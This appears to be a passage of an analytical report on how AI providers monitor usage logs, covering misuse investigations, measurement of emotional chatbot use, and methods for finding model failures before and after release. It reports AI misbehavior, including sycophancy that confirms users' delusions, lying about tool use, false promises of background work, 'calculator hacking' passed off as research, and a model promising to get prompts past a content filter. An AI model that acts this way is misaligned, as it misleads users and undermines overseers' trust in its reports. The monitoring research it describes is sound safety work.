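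Timing is another signal. Social networks have long looked for groups of accounts that repeatedly act at the same moments, whatever they post. Suppose that each of 1,000 unrelated accounts sends requests in ten different minutes of a week, chosen at random. About 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs of accounts would share at least one minute by chance, but the probability that even one pair would share three or more is about 4%. Accounts that run on the same schedule might share all ten. Real users are mostly active at similar times of day, so a provider would need a stricter test, but it could run one without reading any conversations.

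Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that timing helped expose. In September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic saw as a sign of coordination. The sites also ran on shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to one operator, the French advertising agency LKM Company.

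Shared hosting, payment details or signup data can link accounts even when their conversations have nothing in common, but each of these signals has gaps. The keyword spammers used the free version of Claude, so there may have been no payment details to compare. Innocent people can also share an internet address, for instance at a university.

The same report includes a case where searching for links between accounts would probably have failed. At least four people who worked for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement used Claude in a campaign aimed at Iranians. Their accounts had no shared infrastructure or visible signs of coordination, but they all used the same AI agent platform and followed the same playbook, which included reusable files of instructions. Comparing the content could therefore have connected them. This is a better argument for content-based methods than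 any of Clio's three cases, although Anthropic credits the discovery to its investigations and doesn't mention clustering.

To test fairly whether Anthropic needed semantic grouping, investigators could run Clio, a near-duplicate search and a comparison of account data on the same week of traffic. They would then check the leads from all three without knowing which method had produced them. Networks that only Clio found would show what it adds. In the published cases, Clio found the networks first, but those cases don't show whether a simpler method would have found them a week later or a month earlier.

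### How investigators noticed other operations

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some indication of how often clustering provides the first lead. It describes nine influence operations (deceptive efforts to shape public opinion) and explains, at least briefly, how Anthropic found each one.

| Operation | Claude accounts reported | First lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
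| LKM's fake news sites | 1 | Ongoing investigations in the region |
| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | 1 | "Internal detections" |
| Writing for Russian state media | 4 | "Internal detections" |
| Iranian state propaganda | 3 | Internal investigations |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | Internal investigations |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | Not stated | Internal investigations |
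| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates | 1 | Internal investigations |

None of the nine accounts mentions clustering, but it could have played a part, since "internal detections" might include Clio. Anthropic says that planning a campaign and writing its material produce signals that its systems are "trained to detect", which sounds more like classifiers.

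Five of the nine operations each used a single Claude account, so a method that compares accounts had nothing to connect. Anthropic traced all of LKM's network to one Claude account. The network had about 70 accounts on the social network X, more than 250 other accounts that posted comments, and at least 8,913 published articles. The Claude account produced articles in bulk, while the coordination took place on social media, where Anthropic can't observe it directly.

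Hierarchical summarization seems better suited to such cases. A report on LKM's account could have shown that it kept rewriting the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Kenyan operator was even easier to recognize, because it asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments rather than a coordinated campaign. A classifier with a suitable category could probably have caught this from one conversation.

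The operation in Bangladesh most resembles the keyword network found with Clio. One person used 29 accounts and a custom program to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. This produced at least 1,500 headlines favoring one political party. The requests were similar in content, identical in format and spread over many accounts, so clustering, string matching or a simple count of requests could plausibly have found them. Anthropic doesn't say what prompted the investigation that did.

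Tips can reveal connections that a provider's own logs don't contain, such as earlier activity on another platform. All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the radio station in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. OpenAI had seen the Kenyan activity return to its own platform and told Anthropic, which then found the account on Claude.

The nine cases don't show what share of all operations each method finds, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its report. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it found them through "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations" but doesn't say how many came from each.

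Reviewers can also find many cases of misuse without comparing accounts. Anthropic's August 2025 report covers a large extortion operation, the sale of AI-generated ransomware and a fraudulent employment scheme run from North Korea. A reviewer could probably recognize the extortion and the ransomware from one account's conversations. The employment scheme would be harder to recognize, because a request for help with a job looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows who is applying.

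After at least five of the nine influence cases, Anthropic built automated detection based on the operation's characteristic behavior. In several cases, the aim was to catch the same people if they came back, and Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to try. This detection depends on operators keeping some of the same habits.

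## Measuring emotional uses of chatbots

Affective use means using a chatbot for emotional support, personal advice, companionship or role-play. Most of it breaks no rules, and people have little reason to disguise it, so an analyst browsing clusters should find it easily. But the main company studies all started with a written definition and used clustering later or not at all. Their results depend heavily on what those definitions included.

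### Who noticed first

No single discovery brought emotional use to light. The published record gives this order of events:

- October and November 2024: OpenAI ran classifiers for emotional cues on nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, then surveyed users about whether they saw ChatGPT as a friend. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, drew the categories from earlier research and from red-teaming of the model GPT-4o.
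- April 2025: OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It withdrew the update within days, after early usage and user feedback showed a problem, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- June 26, 2025: Anthropic published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called it the company's first formal acknowledgment of this use, and noted that anecdotes were already widespread.
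- July 30, 2025: Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined OpenAI and chatbot flattery, prompted by the journalist Kashmir Hill's article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".
- September 2, 2025: In OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.
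- October 27, 2025: OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

Users were therefore talking about emotional use before Anthropic published any figures on it. OpenAI's researchers were measuring it by late 2024, using categories that other people's work had suggested. Neither company reports that an analyst discovered emotional use by browsing clusters.

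Clinicians are harder to place in this order. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues that linked long chatbot conversations to delusional beliefs, but the 2025 publication date doesn't show when clinicians first saw such patients.

### Choosing which conversations count

Phang and colleagues used 25 classifiers, each consisting of one question put to a language model. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence, and self-doubt or self-worth. The other 20 detect specific behavior, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Each of these runs only if a related broad classifier returned a yes. This saves a lot of computing, but the study would miss the pet names in a cheerful conversation if the broad classifiers didn't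 flag it.

The study covered more than three million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, its spoken version of ChatGPT, with randomly chosen users of the same feature. Heavy users were people who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Because the conversations weren't a random sample of traffic, the study can't be used to estimate how common emotional use is across ChatGPT. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most people triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in over half of their conversations.

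Anthropic started from a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations on free and Pro accounts in April 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku first removed conversations that mainly asked for content, such as blog posts or stories. It then looked for six affective categories in the rest: counseling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play and sexual role-play. Anthropic also dropped role-play with fewer than four user messages. That left 131,484 conversations, or

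131,484 / 4,459,238 ≈ 2.9%.

Clio clustered the topics and concerns in these conversations only after that, so the 2.9% is a classifier's flag rate. Clustering could show what people discussed within the six categories, but it couldn't find emotional uses that the categories left out.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A classifier assigned each message to one of 24 fixed topics, using part of the preceding conversation as context. "Relationships and Personal Reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages, and "Games and Role Play" for 0.4%.

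A separate classifier in the same study sorted messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. It put 11% under Expressing, which OpenAI describes as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. A reader could quote either 1.9% or 11% as the emotional share of ChatGPT use, but they measure different things.

### Why the shares differ

Marc Zao-Sanders arrived at an even higher estimate without using logs. In 2025, he collected posts and articles from sites such as Reddit and Quora and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think his sample was unrepresentative. That seems likely, because people have more reason to write about getting a chatbot's help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet. But the same bias makes public posts a good place to notice new uses.

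The unit of counting can change a share a lot. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations are emotional and have 50 user messages each, while the other 980 have five each. Emotional conversations make up 2% of conversations but

(20 × 50) / (20 × 50 + 980 × 5) ≈ 17%

of messages. If 100 people held these conversations, the share of users with an emotional one could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they took only one message from each conversation, so their 1.9% is closer to a share of conversations. Even so, ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

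The two companies also defined emotional use differently. Anthropic allowed several categories per conversation and counted coaching for personal growth as affective. Chatterji and colleagues allowed one topic per message, and much of that coaching could fall under "Practical Guidance". Under Anthropic's instructions, help with a personal letter to a friend isn't content creation, so it could still count as affective, but in ChatGPT's categories it would probably count as "Writing".

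Anthropic used clustering to check the boundaries of its six categories. For its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Anthropic had Claude judge whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user, separately from whether it fit one of the categories. The categories covered 86% of the significant conversations. To understand the other 14%, Anthropic clustered all the conversations and looked at the clusters where the two judgments disagreed most. Many of these clusters were about medical information, dream interpretation or poetry.

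Anthropic left these topics out on purpose because it regards them as requests for information. This definition is defensible, but someone asking what a biopsy result means may be more frightened than someone asking for career coaching. The check also covered only conversations that remained after content creation was filtered out, so it couldn't have found a user who was working through grief by writing a story.

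Classifier results also differ between voice and text. In OpenAI's sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. OpenAI also ran a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab, in which participants used either text or one of two voice settings for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished. But in the trial, text conversations triggered the classifiers for the assistant's emotional behavior more often than conversations in either voice setting. Much of the gap in ordinary traffic may therefore come from who chooses voice and what they use it for.

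The trial also measured loneliness, which isn't visible in a log. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialized less with other people. Those who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less. The trial didn't assign how much time people spent using ChatGPT, so lonelier people may have used it more.

Classification errors could also explain part of the difference. If Anthropic's classifier had wrongly labeled 1% of non-affective conversations as affective, these errors would make up about a third of its 2.9%. In a check of 100 conversations, Claude agreed with human raters on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. The "counseling" cluster included requests to draft clinical documents, which suggests that some non-affective conversations were labeled affective. Anthropic presents this drafting as a second purpose of counseling conversations,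 but its definition excludes writing case summaries.

Long conversations cause a different error. In the trial, Phang and colleagues ran the narrower classifiers on each message and flagged the whole conversation if any message triggered one. With a hypothetical false positive rate of 0.5% per message, this rule would wrongly flag 2% of four-message conversations but 39% of hundred-message ones. They acknowledge the bias and adjust for it in an appendix. For the main study of ChatGPT traffic, they had the model classify each conversation as a whole.

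OpenAI found that a few people account for much of the emotional use. Anthropic found at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category, which is compatible with OpenAI's finding because a random sample of conversations rarely includes the same person twice. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 100, someone with 50 companionship conversations would have appeared 0.5 times on average. Anthropic says the 1.15 figure shows only that heavy users didn't drive its results.

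### A job application that turns to distress

Suppose a woman sends a chatbot 12 messages. In the first eight, she asks for help with a job application and advice on telling her manager she wants to leave. In the next three, she writes that she has barely slept for weeks, cries in the car before work, and feels worthless. In the last, she asks for the final version of her cover letter. The three studies would record this conversation differently.

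| Method | What it would probably record |
| --- | --- |
| Phang and colleagues' classifiers | Yes for vulnerability and self-esteem, and probably for seeking support; nothing about the job |
| Anthropic's categories | Nothing, if Haiku decides that the main purpose was the cover letter; otherwise coaching, interpersonal advice or counseling, or several of these |
| Chatterji and colleagues' topics | One message's topic, with a 3 in 12 chance that the message is one of the distressed ones |

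If a sample contained 1,000 conversations like this, the first method could count all of them as emotional, and the third would count about 250. Anthropic's count could be anywhere from zero to 1,000, depending on whether Haiku gives more weight to the distress or to the cover letter, which Anthropic's instructions list as an example of content creation.

Clustering could still miss the user's distress after Anthropic had accepted the conversation. Anthropic used a one-sentence summary of the overall topic, and a summary that mentioned only changing jobs would be accurate. A facet about the user's emotional state would capture the distress better.

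Anthropic's raters had the same difficulty with real conversations. They found it hard to agree on exact topics because users mixed them. Anthropic's example is a work problem that includes advice about a colleague, career coaching and possible burnout. Anthropic therefore allowed several labels per conversation. With a single label, it would have had to choose between the practical and the emotional part.

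### What OpenAI measured before the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI began releasing a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

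Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated evaluations on subjects such as math, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns. The results generally looked good.

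None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, but hadn't made either part of its release process. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

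The A/B test was a poor check because it shared a weakness with the training. The update included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users among its new training signals, and this feedback can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback, so a more agreeable model would score better. If the woman in the example had asked whether to resign that evening, a sycophantic model might have encouraged her, and she might have given it a thumbs-up. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

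Some people at OpenAI knew about the risk before the failure. Its researchers had already surveyed users about friendship with ChatGPT and built classifiers for dependence. Yet OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that personal advice hadn't been "a primary focus", though it had become more common over the previous year, and nobody had made checking for the risk a condition of release. A clustering tool wouldn't have changed that, but it might have produced evidence to support the testers' unease.

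### Classifiers built after the harm was known

By October 2025, OpenAI had written detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's initial estimates of how common these conversations were.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
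| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, so the choice of unit again matters a lot. The two suicide figures also differ in what they count. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. Of 800 million people, 0.15% is 1.2 million and 0.07% is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

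Because this behavior is rare, even a tiny false positive rate could inflate these estimates, and OpenAI doesn't publish their error rates. OpenAI also warns that future estimates may not be comparable to these, because it continues to change its definitions.

The categories mainly cover emergencies. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania, and left out most depression because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases. The woman with the cover letter might not appear in any of the three rows. She is exhausted and feels worthless, but she hasn't mentioned suicide, shown signs of psychosis or become attached to the chatbot.

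Classifiers let a company act on harms that somebody has defined, as well as count them. OpenAI estimates that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in these areas. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons use different conversations and older models, so the clinicians' lower figures don't contradict OpenAI's estimate. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings, which leaves doubt about what a good reply is.

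OpenAI also started using automatic detection during conversations. In September 2025, ChatGPT's head Nick Turley said the company was testing a system that could switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decided message by message, and the switch was temporary. In the job application conversation, it might have switched when the woman mentioned her lack of sleep and switched back when she asked for the cover letter. In May 2026, OpenAI was still working on detecting signs of risk that are "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

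### What clustering added to the disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues looked at what the chatbot did to the user's judgment instead of whether the topic was emotional. By their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. A single conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

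- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user lets the assistant make personal decisions or write the messages that carry them out.

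The woman who feels worthless would count as vulnerable, which the study treats as something that can make these harms more likely. The other three ratings would depend on the assistant's replies. If it helped her think through her options, all three could be "none". If it repeatedly called her manager toxic and wrote a resignation letter that she sent without changes, the conversation would probably score higher on value judgment and action. A method based only on topics would not distinguish the two versions.

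The study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe, and summarized the behavior behind each rating. The researchers then clustered the summaries using Clio's method.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

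Sharma and colleagues found signs that the harm had already happened, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

There is only modest evidence that the ratings are accurate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The screening step also dropped just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so the researchers never saw what those contained.

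Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters. The problem most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from Claude making things up. In one cluster, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most clusters, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. It mostly stayed stable in clusters about moral judgments and personal decisions, where users kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

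An engineer who saw only the 0.076% figure might try to make Claude's facts more accurate, but the clusters suggest that the problem is its habit of agreeing with users. The estimates are rough because Claude coded each cluster's description and the researchers weighted the result by the cluster's size. So if a description mentioned two mechanisms, every conversation in the cluster counted toward both.

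The clusters also exposed a classifier error. The category "authority projection" was meant to capture users who treat the AI as an authority over them. Among 539 conversations in this category, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the AI call them "Master" or act as a servant. A count of the category would have hidden this error, but the researchers could see it by reading just eight cluster descriptions.

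But the researchers clustered only the conversations left after two rounds of selection, as in Anthropic's 2025 study, so the clusters couldn't reveal a kind of harm that had been screened out as irrelevant. To look for that, they would have had to cluster some of the discarded conversations as well.

User ratings could not replace either method. Among more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only in conversations with signs that users had already acted or made judgments against their own values, and these signs often included regret.

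This finding makes part of Anthropic's 2025 study less reassuring. Anthropic reported that supportive conversations usually ended slightly more positively than they began, and found it reassuring that there were no clear downward spirals. But the classifier was instructed to rate only tone, with "I feel such peace thinking about death" given as an example of a positive message. A user whose delusion Claude had just confirmed could easily sound happier too. Anthropic did not claim that the benefits lasted, and it deliberately excluded delusions from the study.

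Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training, would discourage these harms. They had it choose the best of up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts. The share of disempowering replies barely changed, so the preference model didn't reliably discourage them.

In the rated conversations, all three kinds of potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't settle on a cause. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time.

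## Finding unexpected failures by the model itself

A fault in a chatbot can turn up in conversations about any topic. If an analyst groups conversations by topic, the failures are spread across the groups, and no group has enough of them to stand out.

### One fault under every topic

Suppose a chatbot falsely promises to work in the background in 0.5% of its conversations, regardless of topic. A sample of 100,000 conversations would include 500 with a false promise. If Clio split the sample by topic into 1,000 clusters of about 100 conversations each, about 600 clusters would contain none of the 500. The worst-affected cluster would probably contain about four, and an accurate title for it wouldn't mention them. But if Clio grouped the conversations by what the assistant did, the same 500 could fill five clusters.

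False promises are 500 times as common in this example as the questions about rationing medicine were in the earlier one, but topic clusters still don't reveal them because they are spread across every topic. A larger sample wouldn't help, since they would still make up about 0.5% of each topic.

Grouping runs by a model's conduct is hard because the task also affects how the model behaves. Dar analyzed four AI agents that had each reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. He counted how often each type of action occurred in each run, then compared the runs on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58, while one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29, so the task mattered more than the model even though the comparison counted only actions.

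One remedy is to use a facet that describes the assistant's conduct, as in the earlier table of six conversations. Sharma and colleagues similarly clustered descriptions of how Claude might distort users' beliefs. But the analyst still has to choose which aspect of conduct to examine. A broader approach is to ask a model an open-ended question about what went wrong.

### Judging without a list

In open-ended judging, a reasoning model reads a conversation and describes what, if anything, the assistant did wrong. It uses its own words, so it can report a fault that nobody has named. The analyst can then cluster the descriptions. Running the reasoning model on every conversation is expensive.

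Sheahan narrowed the search to conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The idea is that users react when an assistant fails them, even if they don't complain outright or realize what happened. The method has three stages:

1. A reasoning model looks for drops in sentiment in past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
2. The model considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the drop. If so, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the effect on the user.
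3. Models cluster and summarize the findings.

Sheahan uses sentiment only to guide the search, not as a goal for the chatbot. The distinction matters because training on users' ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

OpenAI ran these judges on millions of conversations in multiple languages. Conversations with a drop in sentiment were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A twofold difference makes the search more efficient but leaves a lot out. If 5% of conversations deteriorated, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only

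(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 9.5%

of the conversations with violations. If a third of all conversations deteriorated, the figure would be 50%. Sheahan doesn't publish the actual share, so the method's recall is unknown.

Besides the false promises, the repeated questions and the gift-card message described earlier, Sheahan gives four examples:

| What the assistant did | How the user reacted |
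| --- | --- |
| Gave the wrong location for an earthquake the user had felt, and insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby | Questioned the answer several times |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, which they didn't | Became frustrated as the attempts failed |
| Wrote spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows, after an ambiguous request | Reported that the code had deleted all their data |
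| Gave escalating advice on how to make a girl cry | Became anxious and tied their own worth to her reply |

These faults mostly involve different topics, and a classifier for one would probably miss the others. The judges also had to interpret the conversations. In the earthquake case, for example, the judge recognized that the assistant relied on outdated sources and was too confident in them.

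As a check, Sheahan compared the clusters for different models. The judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These results matched users' complaints on social media and OpenAI's own tests. The match is some evidence that the judges are accurate, but people already knew about these differences.

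Sheahan also tested the judges against human experts' severity ratings on a separate set of conversations from real traffic and red-teaming. GPT-5 found more of the real faults and rated their severity more accurately than the older reasoning model o3, which did better on both than the still older o1. But the set contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does, so precision would probably be lower in real use.

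### What users don't notice

The method's main limit is that it depends on users reacting to the failure in the conversation. In the spreadsheet case, the fault was hard to spot until the user ran the code, lost the data and came back to complain. If the user had discovered the loss a week later and never returned, the conversation would have contained no sign of it.

Sheahan reports that some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users. The judge can find such faults because it reads the whole conversation and can find a second problem while looking into the first. But the search only covers conversations that show a drop in sentiment, so it could miss one where a user believes a wrong answer about a drug dose, thanks the assistant and leaves.

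A drop in sentiment can also lead to the right conversation for the wrong reason. The judge flagged the gift-card case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", because the messages the user was rewriting mentioned distress. The user may have felt no distress, particularly if this was a scam.

Flattery is probably the hardest failure to find this way because users tend to like it, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. OpenAI could estimate how many failures the sentiment filter misses by having the same judges read a random sample of conversations that didn't deteriorate.

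### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Sheahan's method finds failures only after users have experienced them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation that looks for failures before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick a user message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
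2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of tracked categories, then fix the grading instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results.

The third step is open-ended, and the fourth uses classifiers. Replaying conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

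The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of four GPT models from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' products and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine cover behavior such as lying about tools, claiming to work in the background and asking for needless confirmation. These nine refine categories that OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. At least two of Sheahan's seven examples, the false promises and the repeated questions, therefore resemble faults that OpenAI had named a month earlier.

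### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. Their main analysis instead uses forecasts they registered after the release, when they had improved the simulation. They hadn't yet looked at the real failure rates, so they couldn't fit these forecasts to the results.

They measure error as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

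OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. A forecast is off by that factor if it predicts 15 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate is 10, or vice versa. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
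| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Presenting facts the model had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but emotional reliance rose by a factor of 2.5.

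OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 measurements in these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. This is good evidence that a random sample of traffic can be more informative about ordinary use than a set of hard cases.

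The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score wasn't better. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose failure rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation because it leaves out the categories in which assuming no change worked well, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

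Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers showed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic and comparing the result with its actual replies. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect copy of the environment. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since corrected.

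Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In simulations based on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model also had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

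### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. For instance, if a user asked how fast a town had grown between two censuses, the model might do the division in the browser tool and present the result as research. The answer could be correct, so the user would have no reason to be annoyed, and Sheahan's method would probably miss it.

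Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They call the behavior the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. But they tested the search retrospectively, when OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking. OpenAI writes in its summary that the method "was able to surface" the behavior before release, but elsewhere in the summary uses the more cautious "would have surfaced".

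By March 2026, OpenAI had given calculator hacking its own category in its deception tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations." OpenAI added the category to an older set of tests, citing its earlier research on GPT-5.1. Classifying the behavior as deception doesn't show that a broad deception classifier found it.

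It is unclear from these three accounts whether a classifier, an open-ended search or a person first found calculator hacking, but they show that an automated search can identify it. This was a fairly easy test, though, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common than any other misaligned behavior in the study.

If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the search could easily have missed it before release. The simulation used to forecast that model's behavior produced 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, so a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about three. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

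The researchers also searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations should contain

700,000 × 0.0000286 ≈ 20

cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing at least one in this way to no more than 5%. But the calculation assumes that the search recognizes every kind that appears ten times or more. Calculator hacking supports that assumption with a single example, and an easy one.

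### Goblins in every kind of answer

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another fault in OpenAI's models that was harmless in any one conversation. The models began to use more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, whatever the topic. A judge that read a single answer with a "little goblin" in it would have had little reason to object.

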